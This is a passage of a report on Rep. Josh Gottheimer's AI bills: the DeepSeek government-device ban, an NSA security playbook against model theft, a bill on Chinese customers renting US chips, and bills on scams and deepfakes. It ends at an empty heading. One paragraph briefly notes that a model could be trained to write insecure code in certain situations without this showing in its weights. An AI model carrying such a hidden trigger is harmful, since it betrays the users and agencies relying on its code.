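# Josh Gottheimer's AI bills on deepfakes, national security and China

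## Gottheimer's career, committee posts and general position on AI

Josh Gottheimer is a Democratic member of the US House of Representatives who has represented New Jersey's 5th district, in the north of the state, since January 2017. Between 2023 and late 2026 he regularly put out bills, letters and statements on artificial intelligence. Some target China, such as a ban on the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek on government devices and limits on Chinese access to American chips and cloud computing. Others address harms at home, including a bill to label AI-made content. He and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the Stop Rogue AI Act, which deals with AI systems that act with little human direction, CBS News reported in *N.J. Rep. Josh Gottheimer calls for artificial intelligence guardrails with bipartisan bill*. Gottheimer has also backed several bills meant to get more AI built and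 used.

### Career

Gottheimer joined Bill Clinton's White House as a speechwriter in 1998, aged 23, and stayed until the administration ended. After Harvard Law School he worked for Ford, the public relations firm Burson-Marsteller and the Federal Communications Commission, where he led a broadband initiative. He then became a strategist at Microsoft. In 2016 he beat Scott Garrett, a seven-term Republican, by 51.1 percent to 46.7 in a district that Donald Trump narrowly carried on the same day.

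Gottheimer belongs to the Blue Dogs, a group of centrist Democrats, and The Free Press' *Rep. Josh Gottheimer* describes him as a founder and vice chairman of the Problem Solvers Caucus, which brings together House members of both parties. He has also worked with a Republican on most of his AI bills. These Republicans include Lawler, Darin LaHood of Illinois, who joined him on the DeepSeek ban, and Jay Obernolte of California, who joined him on a bill about AI in schools.

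In 2025 Gottheimer ran for governor of New Jersey and came fourth in the Democratic primary with 11.8 percent of the vote. One of his advertisements used AI to show him shirtless, boxing with Trump. In November 2026 he won re-election to the House with 62.6 percent of the vote, against 34.4 percent for the Republican Sean Kirrane.

### What his posts let him do

Gottheimer's most relevant post for AI and national security is his seat on the House Intelligence Committee. The committee reviews the budgets and operations of the country's spy agencies and prepares the bill that authorizes their funding, according to Legisletter's *Representative Josh Gottheimer, Democratic from New Jersey*. It announced its subcommittee leaders in February 2025, and its *House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence Adopts 119th Congress Rules* (2025) lists Gottheimer as ranking member, the senior member of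 the minority party, on the Subcommittee on the National Security Agency and Cyber, which LaHood chairs. The National Security Agency intercepts foreign communications and helps protect sensitive government networks.

The post gives him classified briefings, time to question officials and a chance to amend that funding bill. The chair, not Gottheimer, calls hearings and decides which bills the subcommittee takes up. The committee also does not write the rules for private companies. The Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls (the government's limits on selling advanced chips abroad), and the Energy and Commerce Committee handles most consumer regulation. Gottheimer may know a good deal about Chinese AI that he cannot publish, so when he warns of a threat, outsiders can judge only the public evidence and have to take the rest on trust.

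He also sits on the Financial Services Committee, which oversees banks, securities markets and their regulators. The House Financial Services Committee's *Electing Minority Members to the subcommittees of the Committee on Financial Services* (2025) places him on the Capital Markets subcommittee, and wtfvote.us' *Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence Subcommittee* lists him on the panel that handles AI in finance. In July 2026 he used his seat to ask Kevin Warsh, the new Federal Reserve chair, how AI would affect jobs, wages and the Fed's goals of stable prices and high employment, according to his office's *Gottheimer Questions New Federal Reserve Chair Warsh On AI* (2026). The committee has jurisdiction over banks that use AI to decide on loans, but little over the laboratories that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

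### The House Democratic AI commission

Since December 2025, Gottheimer has co-chaired the House Commission on Artificial Intelligence and the Innovation Economy. Despite its name, the commission is a party body with only Democratic members (Fox, 2025, *Gottheimer will co-chair new House Dem commission on AI*), and it carries the least formal power of his posts. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, set it up after complaining that Republicans had abandoned an earlier bipartisan task force.

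Jeffries asked the commission to spend 2026 building expertise with industry, other interested groups and the committees that write AI law, according to the Office of Rep. Zoe Lofgren's *Leader Jeffries Announces New House Democratic Commission on AI* (2025). Gottheimer co-chairs it with Ted Lieu of California and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. Lofgren and Frank Pallone also have leadership seats because they are the senior Democrats on the Science and the Energy and Commerce committees, which is sensible because those committees would do much of the drafting. In his office's *Gottheimer to Co-Chair New House Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Gottheimer described the work as crafting the party's AI agenda, educating its members and hosting briefings. In May 2026 the three co-chairs spent two days in the San Francisco Bay Area meeting researchers, students and labor experts,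 according to his office's *AI Commission Co-Chairs Lieu, Foushee, Gottheimer Travel to California’s Bay Area* (2026).

The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy cannot subpoena anyone or send a bill to the floor, but it can give or withhold the party's support. In June 2026, it withheld support from a draft of a broad AI law that Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had circulated. In *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026), the commission's members wrote that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment" and could not serve as a basis for talks. They did not name any clause they objected to or offer text of their own.

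It is strange for a founder of the Problem Solvers Caucus to put this on his website. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) described a party divided between compromise with Republicans and sweeping regulation, and Gottheimer partly supports each. Gottheimer and Obernolte announced their schools bill three months after the commission turned down Obernolte's draft. Gottheimer most likely works with Republicans on narrow bills and stays with his party on the general framework, but he has not said so explicitly.

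### How a House bill moves, and when it lapses

A member introduces a bill, and the Speaker refers it to the committee that covers its subject. Most bills stop there, because the committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing and a markup, the session in which members amend a text and vote on whether to send it on. The majority's leaders then decide what reaches the floor. A bill with wide support can pass quickly with a two-thirds vote; others need a simple majority, usually under terms that the Rules Committee sets. The Senate has to pass the same text, and the president has to sign it unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto. Because so few bills get through on their own, members try to add their text to a bill that Congress expects to pass every year, above all the National Defense Authorization Act, which sets defense policy, or the Intelligence Authorization Act,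 which is often included in it. They can do this through an amendment in committee or on the floor, or during the final talks between the chambers. This can fail too. Fox recounts that negotiators considered adding a ban on state AI regulation to the defense act in the fall of 2025 but dropped it after members of both parties objected. Bills that have not been enacted when a Congress's two-year term ends lapse. The 119th Congress ends on January 3, 2027, after which a sponsor must reintroduce the text under a new number.

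In September 2022, the House passed Gottheimer's Invest to Protect Act, a bill to fund small police departments. It never became law, and he reintroduced it in May 2023.

His prospects look better this time, since Democrats take control of both chambers and gain subpoena power on the day the old bills expire, as Hendrix and Jackson (2026) note in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*. Democrats will hold the committee chairs and choose what comes to a vote. Gottheimer is well placed to move from ranking member to chair of a subcommittee, although that depends on his party's leaders. The subpoena power could also matter for his work on chips, because Jeffries has already promised to investigate the chipmaker Nvidia and the Commerce Department, which administers the export controls.

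Gottheimer will have competition for floor time. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) describes plans for many bills on AI systems and data centers, after a Republican Congress that mostly promoted the industry. Trump can still veto bills, and McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from his administration, which has a hands-off policy on AI. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate. These conditions favor a modest bill with a Republican co-lead over a bolder bill without one, which suits the way Gottheimer already works.

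### Win the race, with guardrails

Gottheimer has largely maintained across his statements that America must stay ahead of its rivals in AI, especially China, and that Congress must set limits as it does so. In a short statement when he joined the commission, he called the technology's potential "boundless" and asked for "guardrails". His office's announcement included economic forecasts and a warning that DeepSeek spreads propaganda and threatens Americans' data.

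Gottheimer's office wrote that AI would raise US economic output by 1.5 percent by 2035 and 3.7 percent by 2075, and also that productivity "will skyrocket". These claims don't fit together very well, because a gain of 1.5 percent over ten years adds only about 0.15 percentage points to annual growth. That would be welcome, but the case for racing China rests much more on security than on economic gains of this size.

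He gave his fullest account of the balance in September 2026 at a middle school in Ridgewood, New Jersey, in remarks his office published with *Gottheimer Unveils Bipartisan Back-to-School Agenda for AI in K-12 Education* (2026). New York City had just barred students through eighth grade from using AI tools. Gottheimer also wanted fewer screens and more work on paper, and he cited a poll in which nearly two in three students admitted cheating with AI, but he called the ban "sticking your head in the sand". He argued that children in China and India were already learning to use the technology, and that American children who first encountered it on graduation day would fall behind.

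That last step overstates his case. By his own description, New York still allows high school students restricted access, so they would encounter AI in school some years before they graduate. He argues more convincingly, by comparison with the computer labs of the 1980s and 1990s, that students will pick up a new tool anyway and a teacher can show them its limits. It is less clear whether that holds for a tool that can do the homework itself, though his proposal at least includes a study of how schools use the money.

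Gottheimer does support some bans. In the same speech he backed keeping phones out of classrooms, and he wants DeepSeek off government devices. He tends to favor bans when the supplier is Chinese, and training, standards or oversight when the AI is American.

Four of his bills belong to the promoting half of his position:

- The Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act would have financial regulators set up labs in which firms could test AI projects under lighter rules and with less fear of enforcement.
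- The Liquid Cooling for AI Act would support technology that cools data centers with liquid, in order to make them more efficient and hold down energy costs.
- The Growing University AI Research for Defense (GUARD) Act would establish an AI institute at a senior military college.
- The AI LABS Act, his bill with Obernolte, would direct the Department of Education to help schools pay for AI labs and teacher training, through a new grant program or existing ones.

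### The contrast with Bernie Sanders

Unlike Gottheimer, Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont who caucuses with the Democrats, starts from the question of who will own AI and collect the profits. By June 2026 he was promoting a plan to give the public a 50 percent stake in AI companies, which CNN's *The Source with Kaitlan Collins* (2026) covered. In December 2025 he had also called for a moratorium on new data centers, whereas Gottheimer wants data centers to run cooler.

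Gottheimer and Sanders differ partly in temperament, but they also disagree about public ownership of the AI industry. Gottheimer's four bills promoting AI would not change who owns the industry. In the same month that Sanders was pressing for public stakes, Gottheimer and nine other House Democrats signed a pro-capitalist pledge. Lieu, his fellow co-chair, had gone further when the commission began, listing government ownership of tech companies among the Trump administration's mistakes.

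Sanders has a point that guardrails do not address, because a law can stop a model from helping with a cyberattack and still leave nearly all the gains from AI with a few shareholders. Gottheimer's question to Warsh about jobs and wages shows that he sees the problem, but asking the Fed chair about it is far from a remedy. One objection to Sanders's proposal is that a half-share would give the government a direct interest in the profits of firms it is supposed to police. If it scared off investors, it would also slow the companies that Gottheimer wants to see beat China. How much that second objection matters depends on how close one thinks the race is.

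### His technology shares

Gottheimer also has a personal stake in the industry. *The Democrats’ New AI Panel Is Led by Big Tech Allies* (Shaw and Moore, 2025) reported that he held up to tens of millions of dollars in tech giants that were lobbying against state AI regulation. The figure is an upper bound because members of Congress disclose the value of their assets in broad ranges. Earlier that year, *Gottheimer, Who Pushed TikTok Ban, Invests in Microsoft* (Moore, 2025) reported that he had bought millions of dollars' worth of options in Microsoft, his former employer. Microsoft was then bidding for TikTok, the video app that its Chinese owner had to sell under a law Gottheimer had helped to pass.

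Gottheimer says he does not pick his investments. In a statement to The American Prospect (2025), he said that before taking office he had handed his savings to a third party with "full investment discretion". He also said that he was waiting for Congress to approve a blind trust, had set up an independent trust in the meantime, and supported a law requiring members to use blind trusts.

If the arrangement works as Gottheimer describes, it answers the charge that he trades on what he learns in classified briefings. It does less to address the worry that his investments influence his bills, because he can still see from his disclosure forms which companies he has money in, whoever placed the trades. A blind trust is designed to prevent an owner from knowing this. The forms alone cannot prove that a portfolio has shaped a bill, and owning the shares is legal. *Here Are the Members of Congress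 Invested in the AI Industry* (Moore, 2026) found that one in five members of Congress reports household investments in AI or the businesses that supply it.

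## Bills on Chinese AI: the DeepSeek ban, an NSA security playbook and rented chips

Gottheimer has backed three bills aimed at Chinese AI. One would ban DeepSeek from federal devices, another would have the National Security Agency (NSA) write a plan for protecting American models from theft, and the latest concerns Chinese customers who rent American chips over the internet. None had left committee by mid-2026, but Congress put versions of the DeepSeek ban and the NSA plan into the defense act it passed in December 2025.

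Gottheimer told Confino (2025), in *Congressman sponsoring DeepSeek ban says China has ‘tried many, many’ times*, that China is "our number one adversary" and that "they're aggressive." LaHood, his partner on two of the bills, talks more about a technology race that America must not lose.

### The No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act

DeepSeek is a Hangzhou start-up founded in 2023. Its chief executive also created High-Flyer, a hedge fund that is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to The Lobby News' *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*. DeepSeek's chatbot became the most downloaded app in the United States in early 2025, after the company released a model that performed about as well as American ones and, it claimed, cost a fraction as much to build. Gottheimer and LaHood announced their bill on February 6.

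The *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* (2025), H.R. 1121, would give the director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, 60 days after enactment to write standards requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek from their information technology. Under federal law, information technology includes phones, laptops, servers and some equipment that contractors run for an agency, but not an employee's own phone. The term "executive agency" excludes Congress and the courts.

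The standards would have to include exceptions for law enforcement, national security work and security researchers. An agency using one of these exceptions would have to document how it was limiting the risk.

Gottheimer promised to "immediately ban" DeepSeek from government devices, but the bill's 60-day deadline applies only to writing the standards. The bill sets no deadline for agencies to finish removing the app, so OMB would have to choose one.

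Gottheimer's bill is modeled on the No TikTok on Government Devices Act, which Congress attached to a large spending bill in December 2022. It follows that law almost word for word, with DeepSeek in place of TikTok and High-Flyer in place of TikTok's owner, ByteDance. OMB issued its TikTok standards in February 2023 and gave agencies 30 days to remove the app, which is why Brown (2025), in *House lawmakers propose DeepSeek ban on U.S. government devices*, dates that ban to 2023. On the same timetable, agencies would remove DeepSeek about three months after the bill became law. The bill would not affect private users, unlike the 2024 law that required ByteDance to sell TikTok or have it banned nationwide.

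### What researchers found in DeepSeek's code

The sponsors' main evidence came from Feroot Security, a Canadian cybersecurity company that examined the login system on DeepSeek's website. Its chief executive, Ivan Tsarynny, used AI software to decipher parts of the code. He reported hidden programming that could send user data to CMPassport.com, China Mobile's online registry, according to Silicon UK's *DeepSeek Sends Data To Blacklisted China Mobile*. China Mobile is a state-owned telecommunications company that American regulators have kept out of the US market since 2019. Feroot's *AP News* also describes "fingerprinting" scripts, which collect details about a user's device that can help recognize it later.

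The Associated Press had two academics, Serge Egelman of Berkeley and Joel Reardon of the University of Calgary, check the work, and they confirmed the link (Tau, 2025, *Researchers link DeepSeek’s chatbot to Chinese Mobile*). Reardon told Tau that China Mobile was "somehow involved in registering for DeepSeek".

The researchers saw no data reach China Mobile when they tested logins from North America, but they could not rule out a transfer for some users, according to the version of the report in OrissaPost. Reardon thought the code probably became active for certain users or login methods. The researchers analyzed only the website, not the mobile app, which LaHood promised to take off "federal workers' phones".

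Gottheimer went well beyond these findings. In his office's press release, *Gottheimer, LaHood Introduce New Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Americans from DeepSeek* (2025), he claimed to have evidence that the Chinese Communist Party was "using DeepSeek to steal the sensitive data of U.S. citizens". The researchers had found code that could send login information, which doesn't show that the party was stealing contracts and financial records. Gottheimer also told Confino that he had requested a classified briefing to learn what DeepSeek had collected and how it was connected to the Chinese government. Those were good questions, but he had already claimed to know the answers in his press release.

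There is a case for a device ban regardless of China Mobile, because DeepSeek states in its privacy policy that it stores users' data on servers in China, where the law obliges companies to assist the intelligence services. If a federal employee pastes a draft contract into the chatbot, Beijing can demand it from DeepSeek, even if the app has no hidden code. South Korea's intelligence service had warned that the app "excessively" collected personal data, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers move to ban DeepSeek’s AI from government devices*. Australia, Taiwan, Texas and New York had already restricted it on government devices or systems.

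The ban would also inconvenience federal workers very little, since they have plenty of American chatbots to use instead. That is enough to justify a government's decision about its own phones and laptops, but not a ban on the app for everyone.

### The app and the open weights

The comparison with TikTok has an important limit because DeepSeek publishes its models with open weights. Anyone can download the learned parameters and run the model on their own computers. The prompts then stay on those computers instead of going to Hangzhou, and the user never sees the login page that Feroot examined.

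H.R. 1121 clearly covers DeepSeek's app on a federal employee's work phone. It is less clear whether the bill covers an employee's use of a DeepSeek model that an American cloud company runs in the United States. The bill covers "the DeepSeek application" and any successor application or service that High-Flyer, or a company it owns, develops or provides. A file of model weights is not obviously an application, and the American company provides the service. A lawyer could argue that DeepSeek still "developed" it, but the more natural reading is that the bill doesn't cover the American-hosted model.

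That is the right result if the worry is data going to China. But the sponsors also cited misinformation, as Brown reported, and a model trained to give Beijing's line on Taiwan will still give it when run on a server in Virginia. A developer could also train a model to write insecure code in certain situations, and nobody can yet reliably rule this out by inspecting the weights. Removing the app does little about either problem.

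Another weakness is in the clause on successors, which covers High-Flyer and companies it owns. If High-Flyer only funds DeepSeek and DeepSeek's founder owns it, a new DeepSeek product under another name might fall outside the ban.

### How much of the ban became law

H.R. 1121 began with 17 cosponsors, 11 Democrats and 6 Republicans. BillTrack50 lists others who joined later, including Rob Wittman, a Virginia Republican, and Sarah McBride, a Delaware Democrat. Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, introduced the U.S. Senate's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act* with two Republicans, Jon Husted and Pete Ricketts. The House bill was referred to the Oversight and Government Reform Committee on February 7, 2025, and was still there in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *No DeepSeek on Government Devices Act*.

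Congress instead put two narrower bans into the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. AGORA, a database of AI laws, reproduces both:

- **Intelligence agencies.** AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6604* gives the director of national intelligence 60 days to write standards for removing the DeepSeek application from the agencies' national security systems, including those that contractors run. There are exceptions for national security and research.
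- **The Pentagon.** AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1532* gives the defense secretary 30 days to require the removal of any AI developed by DeepSeek or High-Flyer, or by companies that High-Flyer funds or supports. Contractors may not use it in their work for the department. The secretary can grant waivers for research, testing, military operations and critical missions.

Gottheimer's bill very probably supplied the language of Section 6604, which reads like a version of the bill narrowed to the intelligence agencies. Both use a 60-day period and the term "covered application", and his committee helps write the part of the act that contains the section.

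The Pentagon's ban is better drafted. *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* (Kraus, 2026) points out that it covers all of DeepSeek's models, while the intelligence provision covers only the app. A Pentagon office therefore cannot get around the ban by running the open weights on an American server. Its wording on funding also deals with the uncertainty over who owns DeepSeek.

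If Congress passed H.R. 1121 now, it would mainly extend the DeepSeek ban to civilian departments, such as Agriculture, Education and most of the Treasury. These departments hold tax records, health data and a lot of commercial information, so the gap matters.

Another objection is that banning one company makes little sense when Alibaba and other Chinese firms offer chatbots that raise the same concerns. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, went to the other extreme with a Senate bill to stop all imports of Chinese AI, which could also cut researchers off from models they need to study. Gottheimer presented his ban as a first step while Congress investigated. Section 1532 offers a more sensible next step than Hawley's bill because it requires the defense secretary to consider restricting AI from other companies that are based in adversary countries or under their influence.

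### The NSA security playbook

The *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act*, H.R. 3919, deals with the opposite danger, that China will take American AI. LaHood, the lead sponsor, introduced it on June 11, 2025, though Gottheimer's office announced the next day that Gottheimer had introduced it. The original cosponsors were Gottheimer, Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, then the senior Democrat on the House's China committee. Josh Harder and Eugene Vindman, both Democrats, joined later, according to BillTrack50, which records no action since the bill was referred to the Intelligence Committee on the day it was introduced.

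The bill would have the NSA's AI Security Center write an "AI Security Playbook" covering weaknesses in advanced data centers and at AI developers, the components or ideas that would help a rival most if stolen, and ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. Congress would receive a progress report after 90 days and a final report after 270, with a version for the public and, if necessary, a classified annex.

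The playbook would cover only AI that the NSA's director believes would pose a grave threat to national security if stolen. The bill's examples are systems that match or beat human experts in areas such as biological weapons, hacking, persuasion or improving themselves.

The center would also have to identify any level of security so high that the government would need to be substantially involved in building or overseeing AI. It would then describe a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a secure government facility, with vetted staff and protection against spies. This is only a planning exercise, but it is more ambitious than anything in the sponsors' statements.

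No company would have to follow the playbook. The bill gives the NSA no power to inspect developers or punish them, and it expressly provides that the work on security levels does not authorize regulation. It also provides no new money, as Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted. A critic can fairly ask what voluntary advice adds when the leading laboratories already have strong commercial reasons to guard their models. The best answer is that the NSA knows things about foreign hackers that a company cannot find out for itself. Even with that advice, a laboratory might not pay for expensive defenses that slow down its own researchers.

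A slimmer version is now law. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601 ("Artificial Intelligence security guidance")* (2025) shows that the AI Security Center must write guidance on preventing theft by hostile states, and that the NSA may work with companies on a voluntary basis. Congress added protection against sabotage and supply-chain attacks but left out the 90-day and 270-day reports, the guaranteed public version and the hypothetical government project.

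The House went a little further in its fiscal 2027 defense bill, adopting two related amendments listed in the House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800*. One has the Pentagon assess how well existing security frameworks protect AI data centers from espionage, and the other has it write voluntary guidance for its AI contractors on insider threats. Neither is Gottheimer's, and the five amendments listed under his name concern other subjects, such as smuggling tunnels on the Gaza border and education funding. The House passed the bill in July 2026 on a mainly party-line vote while the Senate's version was stalled, according to Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

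### Did DeepSeek copy American models?

The sponsors justified the playbook partly with a claim about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends a strong model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer needs only ordinary access through a website or a paid account, not the strong model's weights. The resulting model usually picks up some of the original's abilities for much less than they cost to develop.

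His office's *Gottheimer, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Legislation to Defend American AI Innovation* (2025) refers to evidence that DeepSeek used "illegal distillation techniques" on American models, but gives no source. In January 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, spoke of "substantial evidence" that DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models, and Microsoft was investigating whether people connected with DeepSeek had gained unauthorized access to OpenAI's data, Nextgov reported. Sacks did not publish his evidence, and Microsoft's investigation does not by itself show that unauthorized access occurred.

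The accusation has become more believable since then. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that DeepSeek and two other Chinese laboratories had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its model Claude on a large scale. Anthropic has an interest in the matter because it competes with DeepSeek and favors tight export controls, but its account was much more specific than Sacks's. The report does not show how much of DeepSeek's ability came from copying and how much from its own engineers.

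The word "illegal" is harder to defend. Laboratories routinely distill their own large models into cheaper ones. Training a competing model on OpenAI's outputs breaks OpenAI's terms of use, but a breach of contract is not a crime. Breaking into accounts would be a crime, and that is closer to what Microsoft was investigating.

H.R. 3919 covers distillation, since its definition of "technology theft" includes the "exploitation of public interfaces". But the enacted section 6601 has no such definition, so the NSA could reasonably concentrate on hackers and spies. Better data center security would not stop distillation. To do that, a company has to spot customers who ask suspicious patterns of questions and close their accounts. Gottheimer later raised this problem in a letter to Anthropic.

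### The Cloud Security Act and rented chips

American export controls limit sales of advanced AI chips to China, but they do much less to stop Chinese customers from renting chips in other countries over the internet.

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai wants 1,000 advanced Nvidia chips for 90 days. To sell it the chips, Nvidia would need a license, which the Commerce Department can refuse. So the laboratory sets up a company in Singapore, which opens an account with an American cloud provider. At an assumed price of $3 per chip per hour, the rental would cost about $6.5 million. The laboratory uploads its data, trains its model on chips in an American data center and downloads the finished weights. No chip has gone to China, and the rental may be legal unless another rule applies, such as the limits on helping China's military.

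If the provider notices that the customer's bills are being paid from Shanghai, it might want to tell the Commerce Department. But the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally forbids it to give customers' content or records to the government without legal process. The law has exceptions, such as when someone's life is in danger, but none for suspected misuse of chips. The Cloud Security Act would add one, so the provider could report its suspicions without fear of a lawsuit.

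Gottheimer and Moolenaar announced the bill together on June 26, 2026, but gave conflicting accounts of it. *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole* (2026), a release from Gottheimer's office, said that providers could report "voluntarily". In the same release, Moolenaar, who chairs the House's China committee, said the bill "will require" companies to protect their products by "simply verifying the identity of their users".

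The official record of the *Cloud Security Act* (2026), H.R. 9546, shows that Gottheimer's office is right. It gives the bill's purpose as providing "exceptions for notifications" to the government about certain foreign entities, and it cites the parts of the Stored Communications Act that list the existing exceptions. An exception lets a company report but doesn't require it to report or to check anyone's identity.

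Moolenaar seems to have been describing an earlier draft. Gottheimer's *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026), dated January 11, would have made providers verify the identity of foreign customers and notify the intelligence agencies when they found one linked to a listed foreign entity. Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* also described the June bill in that draft's words. The House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026) puts Moolenaar's "require" next to a description of tools that would help companies report.

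The change made the bill much weaker. The January draft would have required the provider to find out who was behind the Singapore company. Under H.R. 9546, the provider can avoid finding out, or find out and say nothing, and keep its $6.5 million. But the draft was also limited, because it let the Commerce Department cut off a customer only for "malicious cyber-enabled activities", which do not obviously include training a chatbot.

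A report to the Commerce Department is also of limited use if the rental breaks no rule. The Remote Access Security Act, H.R. 2683, would do more because it would let the government apply export controls to people who use chips remotely. The House passed it 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026, eeNews Europe reported. The two bills would work well together, since cloud companies would supply tips and the department would have the power to act on them. On its own, Gottheimer's bill would mostly help the government learn how large the problem is.

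Gottheimer formally introduced H.R. 9546 in the House on June 30, 2026, with Moolenaar as its only cosponsor, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It came too late for the fiscal 2026 defense act, and Gottheimer's listed amendments to the fiscal 2027 act do not include it.

Privacy advocates would have reason to dislike the bill because it would let a company give the government a customer's files on a suspicion, without a judge's approval. The company could easily be wrong about who controls a firm with a few Chinese investors. Gottheimer argues that honest companies need "legal clarity" before they can report abuse. A narrower exception, covering payment and ownership records but not the customer's files, would address much of the privacy concern and would still have exposed the company in Singapore.

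The White House and industry oppose tighter chip controls in general, Bloomberg Law's *AI Export Control Measures Aimed at China Gain Steam in US House* (2026) reported when another House committee approved several such bills in April. Chipmakers argue that the controls reduce their sales and push China to develop its own chips. Gottheimer and Moolenaar reply that China should not be able to rent chips it is barred from buying. That argument weakens as the US allows China to buy more chips, and Kraus notes that the Trump administration has been working to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China.

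## Deepfakes and scams: help for older people and labels on AI-made content

Gottheimer was working on fraud against older people well before he led a bill on deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video of things that did not happen. His fraud bills would mostly give investigators money and technical help. His deepfake bill, the Spot the Fakes Act of July 2026, would require a label inside AI-made files. The label could help platforms and journalists, but it would do little to stop scammers, who have a strong incentive to leave it off.

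### Scams against older people

In May 2024 Gottheimer visited a senior center in Fair Lawn, New Jersey, and announced a letter to the heads of Meta and X. He asked them to use crowdsourcing and AI to find posts and accounts that looked like scams against older people, and to put warning labels on them, according to WRNJ Radio's *Gottheimer announces new action to combat senior scams on social media*. He also wanted the companies to limit the reach of suspicious accounts and to show the FBI's fraud hotline to people reporting a scam.

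In these requests, AI is a tool for catching scammers rather than one scammers use. This makes sense because a social network can see when one account has sent the same investment tip to 5,000 retirees, while each retiree sees only one message. The letter had no legal force, but a bill from Daniel Meuser, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, would bar platforms from showing paid fraudulent advertisements unless they had taken reasonable steps to prevent them, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's summary of pending bills.

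Gottheimer's most successful bill in this area is the Senior Security Act, H.R. 2593, which he led with Ann Wagner, a Missouri Republican. It would create a task force at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates investment markets, to identify the problems older investors face and recommend changes to rules and laws. The task force would report to Congress every two years. The House passed the bill unanimously in July 2025, according to his office's *House Unanimously Passes Gottheimer’s Bipartisan Bill to Fight Back* (2025). The House also passed a version in 2023, but it never became law.

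The announcement does not mention AI or deepfakes. The task force could still cover them, since its reports would have to describe recent "trends and innovations" that affect older investors. But it would have no new power to punish anyone, and because it would report only every two years, its information on scams would often be out of date.

The Guarding Unprotected Aging Retirees from Deception (GUARD) Act would help the police more directly. Gottheimer introduced it in April 2025 with two Republicans, Zach Nunn of Iowa and Scott Fitzgerald of Wisconsin. It is separate from his university research bill with the same acronym. State and local police could spend certain existing federal grants on investigating fraud against retirees, and federal agencies could help them trace cryptocurrency payments. The main target is "pig butchering", in which a scammer slowly wins a victim's trust and then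 persuades them to put their savings into a fake investment. His office's *Gottheimer Leads Bipartisan Bill to Protect Seniors From Scams* (2025) does not mention AI in connection with this bill either.

That omission matters less than it might seem. If a scammer clones a grandson's voice and asks for $9,000 in cryptocurrency, the police need to trace the money, and they would do it the same way if a human actor had made the call. Fraud is already a crime with or without AI. Many local forces lack people who can trace the payments, and the GUARD Act addresses that shortage.

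Nunn also has a bill that addresses AI by name, the *AI PLAN Act* (2025), which he introduced with Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require the Treasury, Homeland Security and Commerce departments to report each year on how the government defends people and markets against financial crime committed with AI. Each report would have to consider deepfakes, voice cloning and synthetic identities, and the departments would then recommend new laws. Gottheimer was not an original sponsor, although the bill went to the Financial Services Committee, on which he sits.

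### His deepfake record before 2026

Before 2026, Gottheimer mostly cosponsored other members' bills on deepfakes. In the previous Congress, he cosponsored a bill by Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, that would have required AI companies to put machine-readable disclosures in the audio, images and video their tools produced, and large platforms to show those disclosures to users. The bill died in committee in January 2025, according to BillTrack50.

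Other members of Congress did more than Gottheimer on sexual deepfakes. The issue became a local one in November 2023, after students at Westfield High School in New Jersey allegedly used AI to make fake pornographic images of classmates. Tom Kean Jr., the Republican who represents Westfield, responded with a bill requiring visible labels on AI-made content, according to his office's *Kean Introduces Bill to Provide More Transparency on AI-Generated Content* (2023).

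Joe Morelle, a New York Democrat, wrote the Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act. He promoted it with Francesca Mani, a student targeted by classmates, and her mother Dorota, according to his office's *Congressman Joe Morelle Takes Action to End AI Generated Deepfake Pornography* (2024). The 2025 version would let victims sue for $150,000 or their actual losses and make it a crime to share intimate deepfakes to harass someone. Kean was its first cosponsor, in March 2025. Gottheimer joined in late August, according to PRIA's *Preventing Deepfakes of Intimate Images Act*.

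Gottheimer did not vote on the most important deepfake law that Congress has passed. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a complaint. The House approved it 409 to 2 on April 28, 2025. The Congressional Record (2025) lists Gottheimer as not voting on it or on the other bill voted on that evening, without giving a reason. He was running for governor at the time, and Mikie Sherrill, a rival in the Democratic primary, missed the same two votes. He also did not cosponsor the House version, according to the official record of *Tools to Address Known Exploitation by Immobilizing Technological Deepfakes On Websites* (2025), which lists Kean and Nunn as cosponsors.

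His absence did not change the result and does not show that he opposed the bill, but he can claim little credit for the law.

### The Spot the Fakes Act

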